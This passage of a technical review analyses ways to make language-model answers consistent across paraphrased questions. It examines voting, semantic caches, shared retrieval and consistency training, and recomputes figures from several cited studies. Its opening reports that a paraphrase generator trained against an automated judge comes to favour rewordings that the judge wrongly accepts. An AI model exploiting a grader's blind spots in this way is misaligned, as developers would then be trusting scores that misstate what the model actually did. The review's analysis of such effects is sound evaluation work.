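The writer can earn the second reward with a faithful wording that the answering model handles badly, or with a changed question that the judge mistakes for a faithful one. Training therefore favours paraphrases that the judge wrongly accepts. In a check on 100 questions, human annotators accepted 83% of the paraphrases, 4.5 points below the judge's rate, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. After one paraphrase, GPT-5 failed 6.2% of the TruthfulQA questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B failed 45.5%. If the gap between the annotators and the judge is real, changes in meaning could explain most of GPT-5's failures but few of Qwen2.5-7B's.

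These failure rates also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the prompt suggested devices such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

Yu and colleagues also used the paraphrases for training, pairing those that passed the judge with the correct answers. They tested Qwen3-8B on SimpleQuestions, a set of single-fact questions, with test paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3. Training raised the share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording from 5.7% to 18.3%. They didn't compare this with training on near-copies, so it isn't clear how much the variety of wording contributed.

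### Same answer or same question?

Different questions can have the same correct answer by coincidence, so matching answers, the simplest test of equivalence, don't prove that one question rephrases the other. For example, "Who founded the company?" and "Who runs the company?" have the same answer until the founder leaves. After that, a model that gives the same answer to both will get one of them wrong.

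Stricter tests try to exclude different questions that happen to have the same answer. *SECA* (2025) searches for rewordings that make models answer wrongly. Its checker sees the correct answer and must confirm that the new question has the same answer, that each question entails the other, and that the rewording adds and omits nothing important. PSF-Med requires two questions to have the same yes/no answer for every possible chest X-ray. No one can check them all, so a language model judges whether the answers would differ for any X-ray. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 42 of 500 pairs.

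Campese and Lauriola's test of interchangeable answers is closest to what a developer wants from a uniform answer. The test must be defined more precisely when questions have several valid answers. A loose version requires only that some answer be valid for both questions, while a strict version requires every valid answer to one to be valid for the other. The difference matters once a class contains more than two wordings.

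### How close pairs add up to an error

Freddie Mercury was a British singer who was born in Zanzibar. Each question below is close in meaning to the next:

| Question | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| What nationality was he? | Britain |
| What country was he from? | Britain, Zanzibar |
| Where was he from? | Britain, Zanzibar |
| Where was he born? | Zanzibar |

(Here "Britain" also stands for "British".) Every neighbouring pair passes the loose test. As with the shop's return questions, a model that must answer both questions in each pair the same way must give one answer to the whole chain. Neither "Britain" nor "Zanzibar" is valid for all four wordings, so the model must get at least one wrong. If the four are equally common, the error rate is at least 25% by the total-dissent bound.

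The strict test prevents this by rejecting the first pair, because "Zanzibar" is a valid answer to the second question but not to the first. Two questions pass the strict test only if they have exactly the same valid answers, so if question A passes with B, and B passes with C, then A and C also have the same valid answers.

Checkers make mistakes, and these accumulate along a chain of paraphrases. If each link independently has a 5% chance of containing an undetected change of meaning, a chain of three links has a 14% chance of containing at least one. Comparing every paraphrase with the original keeps chains short, because any two paraphrases are then at most two links apart. This takes nine comparisons for a class of ten wordings, while comparing every pair takes 45. Campese and Lauriola define a class as one in which every pair is equivalent, but their automatic check compares each rewrite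 only with the original.

A training signal that penalises disagreement without forbidding it lets the model answer "Britain" to the first two questions and "Zanzibar" to the last two. All four answers are then valid, and only one neighbouring pair disagrees.

### What wording reveals about the person asking

Wording can also carry information about the asker, such as their expertise or how urgent the question is. "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" and "My husband's had loads of paracetamol today, what's the limit??" ask for the same figure, usually 4 grams, but the answer to the second should also tell the asker to get medical help. A radiologist and a patient may need different explanations of the same enlarged heart. A sensible requirement is that answers to both versions of a question include the requested fact and don't contradict each other, while tone, detail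 and advice can vary.

Some models also change their factual answer when a question's register changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in MedGemma-4B that responds to formal language. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?" It also differed between two questions containing the word "evidence", at 342 for the formal one and 68 for the casual one. Formal wording made the model more cautious about reporting a finding. Of 158 cases where rewording had changed the answer, cancelling the change in this feature restored the original answer in 23. A question's register can't change what is on the X-ray, so in each of these cases the model answered at least one wording incorrectly.

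Yet wording can help a model guess correctly when the image is unclear. Suppose half the questions about unclear X-rays come from a routine form, and 10% of those patients have fluid around the lung. The other half come from doctors who write "Can you check for fluid?" because they already suspect it, and 60% of their patients have it. A model that can't read the image and ignores the wording does best by always answering no, and is wrong in 35% of cases. A model that uses the wording to answer no to the form and yes to the doctors is wrong in 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 25% overall. A hospital might still prefer the model that ignores the wording, because a doctor who wants an independent reading gains nothing from having their suspicion repeated.

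## Can uniform answers be imposed without retraining the model?

Developers can make answers more uniform without changing the model. They can take the most common answer across several rewordings, rewrite every question into a standard form, reuse a stored answer for similar questions, or give the model the same retrieved documents for every wording. Each method can also spread an error to wordings that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

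### Voting over rewordings

To hold a vote, a program has a language model reword the incoming question several ways and collects the generator's answer to each version. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing and returns the most common one.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in many equally common wordings. It gets 60 right in every wording and 20 right in 80% of wordings. It gets the last 20 right in only 30% of wordings and gives a single wrong answer in the other 70%. The table shows the expected number of correct answers if the vote covers all wordings:

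| Questions | Before voting | After voting | After voting, if the wrong answers in the last group scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, right in every wording | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20, right in 80% of wordings | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 20, right in 30% of wordings | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 80 | 100 |

Before the vote, rewording changes the answer to 40 of the 100 questions. Afterwards it changes none, but accuracy falls from 82% to 80% because the vote gains 4 points in the middle group and loses 6 in the last, where wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

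In the right-hand column, the model is still right in 30% of wordings in the last group, but the other 70% are split evenly among seven different wrong answers. The correct answer wins the vote with 30% against 10% for each wrong answer, and accuracy rises to 100%. Accuracy before the vote (82%) and the share of questions that flip (40%) are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use either figure to predict whether voting will help. Pairwise agreement does differ, but the model with less agreement gains more. Two random wordings of a question in the last group get the same answer 58% of the time when one error dominates, and 16% of the time when the errors are scattered.

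Flips disappear completely only if every wording triggers a vote over the same set of rewordings. If the program instead draws five wordings at random for each user, the correct answer wins the vote about 94% of the time in the middle group and 16% of the time in the last group if one wrong answer dominates there. Overall accuracy is 82.1%, almost the same as without voting. If each question has only one wrong answer, the chance that two users get different answers falls from 14.8% to 7.6%. If errors are scattered, the correct answer still wins only 43% of the five-wording votes in the last group, and overall accuracy is 87.5%.

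Faghih and colleagues' majority grades left accuracy exactly unchanged in one case, but they can underestimate the accuracy of a vote among the answers themselves, because they count different wrong answers as if they were all the same.

### When voting backfires

The usual form of voting, self-consistency, repeatedly samples the model's answer to one wording. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured its effect on all 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. He drew 64 samples per question from each of two small models and compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over all 64.

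Voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 56.6% of the questions but raised its average accuracy from 0.342 to 0.369. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 65.7% of them but raised its average from 0.273 to 0.313. The average can rise because many small losses can add up to less than a few large gains. If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of samples and a wrong answer is the most common, voting lowers accuracy on that question by 10 points. If the model is right in 50% of samples and the correct answer is the most common, voting raises accuracy by 50 points. For Qwen, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 66.

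The figure of 56.6% is a poor measure of the amount of harm, because a fall from 2% to zero counts as much as a fall of 47 points. But the rise in average accuracy is also unreliable, because it did not recur on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm his hypotheses. On those, Qwen's average accuracy was 0.3182 before voting and 0.3179 after.

A developer might try to vote only on the questions where it helps. Bahuguna reached 0.486 for Qwen by using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question, but this overstates what is possible because he chose the number and scored it on the same samples. He also tried a rule that didn't use the correct answers. It drew eight samples and accepted their plurality answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This rule reached 0.368, no better than always voting. Agreement was a poor guide because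 samples could also agree on a wrong answer. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the plurality answer was correct for only 52.5% of those questions.

All 64 samples used the same wording, so they differed only because of random sampling. If an error depends on a particular phrase, rewording the question could avoid it, and a vote across wordings would then do better than these results suggest. The models were also small, and the questions were hard for them.

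Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can still give the same wrong answer to every version of a question. In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Bahuguna, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across meaning-preserving changes to the input, and 77.7% of those were identical in every version. Voting over these versions could not correct the identical errors, which made up about 47% of all errors (0.60 × 0.777).

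### Rewriting every question into a standard form

Another option is to have a rewriter, usually a language model, turn each incoming question into a plain standard form and pass only that to the generator. If "How long do I have to send this back?" and "What's the deadline for returns?" both become "What is the return period?", the generator receives the same input both times and, with greedy decoding, gives the same answer.

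But the rewriter is also sensitive to wording, so it may turn two paraphrases into different standard forms. The generator's answers can then still differ.

The rewriting step typically errs by losing a detail. If "How long do I have to send this back and get my money?" also becomes "What is the return period?", the customer gets the answer "60 days" when the correct answer is 30. The generator can't correct this because it doesn't receive the part about the money. Including the original question would preserve the detail, but would let the wording influence the answer again.

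A rewriter in a deployed system doesn't know the correct answer, so it may change a question's meaning, as happened with the HotpotQA paraphrases written without the answer in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*. But the prompt for those paraphrases asked for diverse wording, and a rewriter told to stay close to the original question would probably change its meaning less often.

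Rewriting questions into a standard form can raise accuracy if that form is easier for the generator than the wordings it replaces. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a rewriter that always produced a question as easy as the original could raise accuracy from 89.7%, the average over wordings, to 94.0%. But if the rewriter changed the meaning of 5% of questions, and the model got all of those wrong, accuracy would be 0.95 × 94.0% = 89.3%, slightly below the average without rewriting.

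### Reusing stored answers

A semantic cache stores past questions and their answers. For each new question, the cache computes an embedding and finds the stored question whose embedding is most similar. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (a hit), the cache returns the stored answer without calling the language model. Otherwise the model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer. Developers use caches mainly to save time and money, but a cache also gives the same answer to every wording that hits the same entry.

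Even a cache that matched questions perfectly would store the generator's answer to whichever wording arrived first. That wording is effectively a random draw, so expected accuracy in the example with 100 questions would stay at 82%. In the last group, the cache would on average store 6 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and keep returning them until someone removed them.

Real caches also make false hits, where the stored question differs in meaning from the new one. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) measured these for GPTCache, an open-source cache, using pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits matched questions with different meanings. At 0.97, one version of the cache reduced this to about 3% but found only about a fifth of the true duplicates.

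*GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reported better results at a threshold of 0.8, with up to 68.8% of queries answered from the cache and more than 97% of hits judged correct. Cheema and colleagues object that a language model graded the stored answers without reference answers.

Similarity is especially misleading when requests follow a template and differ only in a name or number. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on 10,000 distinct artificial prompts, each of which needed its own response. GPTCache still returned stored responses to similar prompts. The paper's own system, GenCache, generates a response to fit each new prompt. When only the details varied, it answered over 97% of prompts from the cache, with about 2% wrong hits. When the verbs varied too, it answered 84% from the cache and made more errors.

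TweakLLM takes a similar approach to ordinary questions. When it finds a stored question similar to the new one, it gives a small language model both questions and the stored answer, and asks it to adapt that answer. This can restore a missing detail, but it also makes the final answer depend on the user's wording again.

### Limiting the cache's errors

The right threshold differs between stored questions, so vCache, a system by Schroeder and colleagues, learns a separate rule for each entry. Whenever it calls the generator, it checks whether the nearest stored answer would have been correct, and uses these checks to estimate how the chance of a correct hit rises with similarity. The rule is meant to keep the probability of a wrong answer to any query below a limit the operator sets.

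In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) compared such systems on chat prompts, classification prompts, web searches and two streams of queries whose content changed over time. They tested each of the five streams with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% wrong answers, for 15 combinations in total.

| Cache | Combinations in which it broke the limit | Worst error, as a multiple of the limit |
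|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, threshold 0.97 | 6 of 15 | 10.3 |
| GPTCache, threshold 0.99 | 5 of 15 | 5.2 |
| vCache | 1 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 0 of 15 | 0.8 |

Surplus, the researchers' own system, pools evidence across paraphrases of the same query. To estimate how many stored answers are wrong, it sends the generator a random sample of the queries it would otherwise answer from the cache. GPTCache's fixed threshold produces the same errors whatever the limit, so its worst result must be for the 0.5% limit, with errors on about 5.2% of all queries.

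These limits apply to all queries, including those the generator answers afresh, so they can permit a high error rate among cache hits. With a limit of 1% on web searches, vCache answered 3.5% of queries from the cache, and up to 29% of those answers could have been wrong without breaking the limit. On the three streams that didn't change over time, vCache made between 12% and 55% of the errors its limit permitted. At those rates, between about 3% and 16% of the web-search hits would be wrong.

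The limits also depend on what counts as correct. In normal use, vCache compares the stored answer with the generator's new one, so it limits disagreement with the generator rather than factual error. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache and compared its hits with reference answers. Between 62% and 92% of the hits were wrong, because the cache reproduced the answers of a generator that was right only 8% to 38% of the time. A cache in front of a better generator would contain fewer factual errors, but the guarantee would still not cover them.

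A developer can also have a language model judge whether two questions match before the cache reuses an answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that this slows many requests by adding a model call. Its system, Krites, runs the judge after answering the user and saves approved matches for later requests. If the judge wrongly approves a share ε of the pairs it sees, and a share p of traffic later receives approved answers, these approvals add at most ε × p to the error rate. With ε at 5% and p at 20%, they add errors to at most 1% of all queries.

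Krites also returns answers without consulting the judge when similarity is very high. This probably explains why it broke the limit in 9 of the 15 combinations that Cui and colleagues tested, even though they used the benchmark's own labels as the judge.

### Giving every wording the same documents

Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and give the generator the best matches. Two wordings of the same question can then produce different answers because the retriever (the search component) finds different documents, because the generator responds differently to the two wordings, or for both reasons.

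*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* separates these causes. Its retriever selected five Wikipedia passages for each wording. The researchers measured retriever consistency as the number of passages two wordings share, divided by the number of different passages retrieved for the two combined. Two sets of five that share three passages contain seven different ones, so their overlap is 3/7, or 43%. They then gave every paraphrase the passages retrieved for the original question and measured agreement again. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on four question sets are below. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that a language model judged consistent, and exact match is the accuracy on the paraphrases.

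| Question set | Overlap of passages | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages | Exact match, own passages | Exact match, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 36.4% | 33.7% |
| 2Wiki | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 25.9% | 26.9% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 8.3% | 11.0% |

On TriviaQA, sharing the passages removed about half of the disagreement (10.7 of 22.2 points), and on HotpotQA it removed a quarter. The rest comes from the generator, which Con-RAG trains to respond more uniformly.

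Sharing retrieved passages across paraphrases raises agreement more when the paraphrases would otherwise retrieve different passages. On Natural Questions, where answers are longer, it raised agreement from 41.5% to 67.0% for questions whose paraphrases retrieved passages with less than 20% overlap, but only from 64.9% to 69.2% for questions with more than 50% overlap.

Agreement rose in every row of the table, but accuracy rose in only some. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on TriviaQA and fell by 2.7 on HotpotQA. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, it fell from 46.3% to 43.0% on TriviaQA and from 20.9% to 18.2% on HotpotQA, while agreement rose by about 14 points on each. The paper calls the changes in accuracy minor and doesn't explain the falls. Exact match on the original questions is a whole-number percentage for both models on all four sets, which suggests about 100 questions per set, so changes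 of this size could be due to chance. On MuSiQue, most of the agreement must be on wrong answers, since 69.7% of pairs agree but only 15% of answers contain the reference answer.

Using the same documents for every rephrasing can also spread an error from one wording to the others. Suppose a hospital's website has a page with the current visiting times and a notice with outdated ones. "When can I come and see my mother?" retrieves the current page, while "What are the visiting hours?" retrieves the notice, because its title contains that phrase. If the developer uses the documents retrieved for the second question to answer both, the first user also gets the outdated times.

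If the documents alone decide the answer, using the documents retrieved by one randomly chosen wording for every wording leaves expected accuracy unchanged, as would reusing that wording's answer. Sharing documents improves accuracy if the chosen wording is a better search query than most. A developer could also merge the documents that several wordings retrieve. The generator would then receive the current page more often, but it might also receive the old notice and have to choose between them.

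Outside a test, the system also has to recognise that a new question paraphrases an earlier one before it can reuse the documents, as a cache does before it reuses an answer. A mistaken match does less harm than it would with a cache, because the generator still reads the user's own question. If a customer asks how long they have to get a full refund and the system supplies the documents for the return period, the generator can still answer "30 days" if those documents mention the refund deadline.

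## What does training for agreement across phrasings do to accuracy?

Voting, caching and shared documents don't change the generator, but developers can also train it to give the same answer to every wording of a question. The effect on accuracy depends mainly on whether the training signal measures only agreement or also correctness.

### A loss that measures disagreement

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B on yes/no questions with a loss that compares the model's answers to two wordings. Let p(y) be the probability it gives answer y under the first wording, and p′(y) the probability under the second. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

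KL(p‖p′) = the sum of p(y) × ln(p(y)/p′(y)) over all answers y.

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL(p‖p′) and KL(p′‖p) usually differ, so the consistency loss averages them to avoid treating either wording as the standard:

L_cons = ½ × [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)].

With two possible answers, the loss simplifies to half the difference in the probability of "yes" times the difference in margin. In the opening example, the margins were 8.75 and −0.625, which give probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.35, so the loss is ½ × 0.65 × 9.375 = 3.05.

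The loss also determines which answer changes. In this example, its slope is about four times as steep for the second margin as for the first, so if training could adjust the two margins separately, it would mostly push the less certain "no" towards "yes". With two answers, this loss always pushes the less certain one harder, whether or not the more certain one is right.

### How MedGemma learned to say "Yes" to everything

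A model that answers every wording correctly and with certainty has a consistency loss of zero, but so does a model that answers "yes" to every question about every X-ray. The loss can't be negative, so both models minimize it. The loss compares answers only across paraphrases of the same question, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving the same answer to different questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained with this loss alone, hoping that the model would settle on the correct answers. After one pass through the training data, it answered "Yes" to every test question. Half the test questions had the answer "no", so accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. They suggest that the model learned to give a constant answer because that is easier to learn than an answer that depends on the image or the question.

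They then added a term for the correct answer y:

L = L_cons + λ × [−ln p(y) − ln p′(y)].

With λ = 1, a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 incurs a penalty of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2 on every question whose answer is "no". In preliminary runs, a larger λ reduced the gain in consistency, and a smaller one risked partial collapse.

The training used 500 pairs of wordings with known answers and adjusted only a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. The pairs came from the same Boston collection as the first test set below. PadChest is a Spanish collection.

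| Measure | Boston, before | Boston, after | PadChest, before | PadChest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean difference in margin | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

The trained model answered "yes" to 76 of the 158 Boston questions and "no" to 82, close to the true split of 79 each, so it had not started giving the same answer to every question.

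### What three questions out of 158 can show

Flips on the Boston questions fell from 23 to 7, too large a drop to put down to chance. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130. Sadanandan and Behzadan call accuracy stable because this drop isn't statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real loss. If the two results came from separate samples of 158 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would run from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

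Because both models answered the same questions, the interval can be narrower, depending on how many answers changed between right and wrong. If nine became wrong and six became right, the interval would run from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.9. The result therefore rules out anything like the collapse to 50%, but not a loss of 5 points, which would matter to a hospital. The 3-point gain on PadChest's 250 questions is just as uncertain. The two PadChest results after training don't correspond to whole numbers of questions (69.4% of 250 is 173.5), and the paper doesn't explain why.

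The counts imply one graded answer per question, presumably to the original wording. Accuracy on the paraphrases could have changed by a different amount.

The fall in margin differences is weaker evidence than the fall in flips, because training could halve the differences just by halving every margin, without changing any answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also didn't report a run trained with the correct-answer term alone. That term is zero only when the model gives the correct answer to both wordings with certainty, and then the consistency loss is zero too, so ordinary training on the same 500 pairs might have removed some of the flips. In the preliminary runs, giving the consistency term relatively less weight reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests that the term did contribute.

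### Rewarding answers that agree

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The method, PS-GRPO, adapts group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of others sampled at the same time.

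For each training question, the system takes six paraphrases, retrieves documents for each, and samples four answers per paraphrase. It then scores each of the 24 answers by its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases. For n paraphrases with g answers each, the reward for answer j to paraphrase i is

rᵢⱼ = 1/((n−1)g) × the sum of sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ) over all paraphrases u ≠ i and all their answers m,

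where oᵢⱼ is the answer and sim is BLEU, a measure of word overlap that researchers developed for machine translation. Comparing every answer with all those to other paraphrases takes 480 comparisons per question, so the system compares each answer with a random sample of three, which takes 72.

The next step turns rewards into advantages. The system subtracts the mean reward for the paraphrase, μᵢ, and divides by the standard deviation, σᵢ:

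advantage = (rᵢⱼ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia in three paraphrases and sample two answers to each. Similarity is 1 if two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise. The first and third paraphrases each get one "Canberra" and one "Sydney", and the second gets "Canberra" twice. For the first paraphrase, "Canberra" matches three of the four answers to the other paraphrases and gets a reward of 0.75, while "Sydney" matches one and gets 0.25. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes "Canberra" more likely. The two answers to the second paraphrase each get 0.5, so their advantages are zero and they don't contribute to the update. If the two cities were swapped in these samples, the same calculation would make "Sydney" more likely.

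When the correct answer is known, Con-RAG adds an equally weighted reward for correctness, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If similarity and correctness are each scored either 0 or 1, a correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 1, so agreeing on "Sydney" can't earn more than answering "Canberra". But the model has to produce "Canberra" in some samples before training can reinforce it.

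### Much of the gain is in the form of the answers

The table shows results with both rewards, before and after training, for Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B. Accuracy is measured on the original wording of each question. Judged consistency is the share of answer pairs that a language model rated as consistent when each paraphrase retrieved its own documents.

| Question set and model | Exact match (%) | Relaxed match (%) | Judged consistency (%) |
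|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 56 → 77 | 74 → 83 | 77.8 → 91.3 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 37 → 45 | 42 → 48 | 62.5 → 73.6 |
| 2Wiki, Llama | 28 → 39 | 37 → 40 | 65.5 → 77.8 |
| MuSiQue, Llama | 8 → 23 | 12 → 25 | 48.2 → 72.3 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 42 → 60 | 58 → 68 | 73.0 → 81.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20 → 36 | 37 → 38 | 63.6 → 78.2 |
| 2Wiki, Qwen | 13 → 37 | 36 → 37 | 62.6 → 76.6 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 4 → 27 | 9 → 28 | 49.5 → 70.1 |

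Consistency and both measures of accuracy rose in every row, but exact match usually rose much more than relaxed match, which accepts any output that contains the reference answer. On 2Wiki, Qwen's exact match rose by 24 points and its relaxed match by one point. The untrained model already gave the reference answer about as often as the trained one, but surrounded it with other words. The rewards for word overlap were higher for answers without extra words, and training cut answers off at 16 tokens (words or parts of words).

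Relaxed match is also biased, because a long output can contain the reference answer by accident or alongside a wrong one. The true gain is probably between the two measures' estimates, which are 9 and 21 points for Llama on TriviaQA.

The paper doesn't report error bars or the sizes of its test sets. If each set has about 100 questions, as most of the scores suggest, Llama's 21-point rise on TriviaQA is clearly more than chance, but its 8-point rise on HotpotQA might not be.

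Training Qwen on TriviaQA with each reward separately helps to show what each contributes:

| Reward used in training | Exact match | Relaxed match | Judged consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Consistency only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

The paper cites the 9.5-point rise in exact match as evidence that rewarding consistency alone improves accuracy. But relaxed match rose by only one point, so most of the improvement was probably in the format of the answers. The accuracy reward alone raised relaxed match only slightly more, while both rewards together raised it by 10 points. Two other versions of the combined reward, which measured correctness by exact or relaxed match instead of F1, reached 65% and 66%. All three combinations did better than either reward alone, but the differences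 are uncertain because there were so few questions.

### Training without correct answers

For questions that need a longer answer, Con-RAG uses the consistency reward alone. The researchers tested this on Natural Questions and on ELI5, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

| Question set and model | Judged accuracy (%) | Judged consistency (%) |
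|---|---|---|
| ELI5, Llama | 74 → 78 | 62.8 → 72.7 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 61 → 59 | 53.2 → 59.3 |
| ELI5, Qwen | 38 → 58 | 35.3 → 42.8 |

Llama's accuracy rose by four points on one set and fell by two on the other. When the researchers varied how many answers the reward compared, accuracy on Natural Questions after training varied about as much, from 59% to 63%. So there is no clear sign that training without correct answers raised or lowered Llama's accuracy.

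Qwen's unusually low starting point makes its 20-point gain less convincing than it looks. Replacing greedy decoding with slightly random sampling (a temperature of 0.5) raised the untrained Qwen's judged accuracy from 38% to 52%. Training with six versions of the reward, each using a different measure of similarity, produced accuracies between 46% and 58%, and the 58% in the table is the best of these.

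A model might also raise its reward by learning stock answers that suit one set of questions. To check for this, the researchers trained Llama on each of two sets, ELI5 and Natural Questions, and tested it on the other. Consistency still rose, from 62.8% to 69.5% on ELI5 and from 53.2% to 56.8% on Natural Questions. Accuracy stayed at 74% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 57% on Natural Questions. Stock answers would probably have caused a much larger fall. The model could still have learned to be vague in general, since that habit would carry over to new questions.

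Rewarding a model for matching correct answers doesn't always work better than rewarding it for consistency, because for long answers the reward usually measures similarity to a reference text. When the researchers rewarded word overlap with the reference answers on Natural Questions, the model's overlap after training was much higher than with the consistency reward. But its judged accuracy was 52%, compared with 59% with the consistency reward and 61% without training.

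### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Without a reward for correctness, Con-RAG relies on a KL penalty to prevent collapse. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the model's current output distribution and its distribution before training. The researchers set β to 0.05 for long answers and left the penalty out for short answers.

To see how it works, suppose that training maximises reward minus penalty, and that the model always gives one particular answer to a question. The divergence is then −ln q, where q is the probability that the original model gave that answer. A stock phrase with q = 0.000001 costs 0.05 × 13.8 = 0.69, which would cancel most of a reward that can't exceed 1. A wrong answer with q = 0.4 costs only 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.05. The penalty therefore discourages answers that the original model would hardly ever give, but barely protects against its common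 mistakes. (PS-GRPO standardises its rewards, so the real numbers differ.)

This also suggests why MedGemma collapsed but the model trained on TriviaQA with the consistency reward alone did not. "Yes" may already have been a likely answer to every X-ray question, whereas no single answer is likely for all trivia questions. PS-GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so it would rarely reinforce a constant answer such as "Paris". The paper instead says that TriviaQA's short answers prevented collapse by leaving little room for generic outputs, but MedGemma collapsed even though its answers were a single word. The first explanation is still a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

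The paper recommends watching for signs of collapse during training: answers that become shorter or less varied, a rapid rise in divergence from the original model, and growing word overlap while judged consistency or accuracy falls. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers raised word overlap between answers from 14.2 to 37.1 on Natural Questions, but judged consistency fell from 53.2% to 36.2% and judged accuracy from 61% to 22%.

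A complete collapse wouldn't lower judged consistency, but developers can detect it by measuring accuracy. They can also check whether answers to different questions are becoming more alike, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The paper advises choosing β by judged accuracy on held-out questions, because choosing it by the consistency reward would always favour a smaller β.

### Teaching a model to check its own paraphrase

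*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The training instructions told the model to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase, and check that it would choose the same option for both. Each example also included the correct option.

Choi tested this on multiple-choice questions in three wordings each, the original and two paraphrases by other language models. His measure, XParaCon, starts from the model's accuracy on each wording:

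XParaCon = −log₂(the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, averaged over all questions).

A rise of 1 means that the average standard deviation has halved. The test sets contained 470 general-knowledge questions and 1,071 maths questions.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
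| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Accuracy and consistency both improved in four of the six rows. On maths, Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Choi calls this decline minor, but it is more than chance would usually produce on 1,071 questions. Mistral became more accurate on maths but slightly less consistent.

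Like other measures based on correctness, XParaCon counts a model as consistent when it gets all three wordings of a question wrong. Before training, Mistral had a higher XParaCon score than Llama on maths, even though it got less than half as many answers right.

Llama's gains in consistency are also hard to interpret because of how Choi chose the questions. He kept only those that Llama-3.1-8B, before this training, answered correctly under every ordering of the options for just one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on questions selected for its inconsistency. The results for Mistral and Qwen don't have this problem.

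Chain of Guidance also uses fine-tuning. It leads a model through a series of prompts to get consistent answers to paraphrased questions, then trains on those answers. In the Con-RAG researchers' comparison on ELI5, it raised Qwen-2.5-3B's judged accuracy from 38.0% to 40.2% but lowered its judged consistency from 35.3% to 20.4%, although the method is meant to raise consistency. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers lowered consistency even further, to 17.2%, so the drop may come from training models to imitate long written answers in general. The comparison is weak evidence about the method because a rival team ran it, on one small model and one question set.

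### Why accuracy might rise

One of the Con-RAG paper's two explanations for its accuracy gains is that training on paraphrases works like data augmentation and teaches the model to rely on a question's meaning. This fits the TriviaQA results with both rewards, where the correct answer to one wording is also correct for the others. It fits training without correct answers less well, because a consistency reward reinforces whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong.

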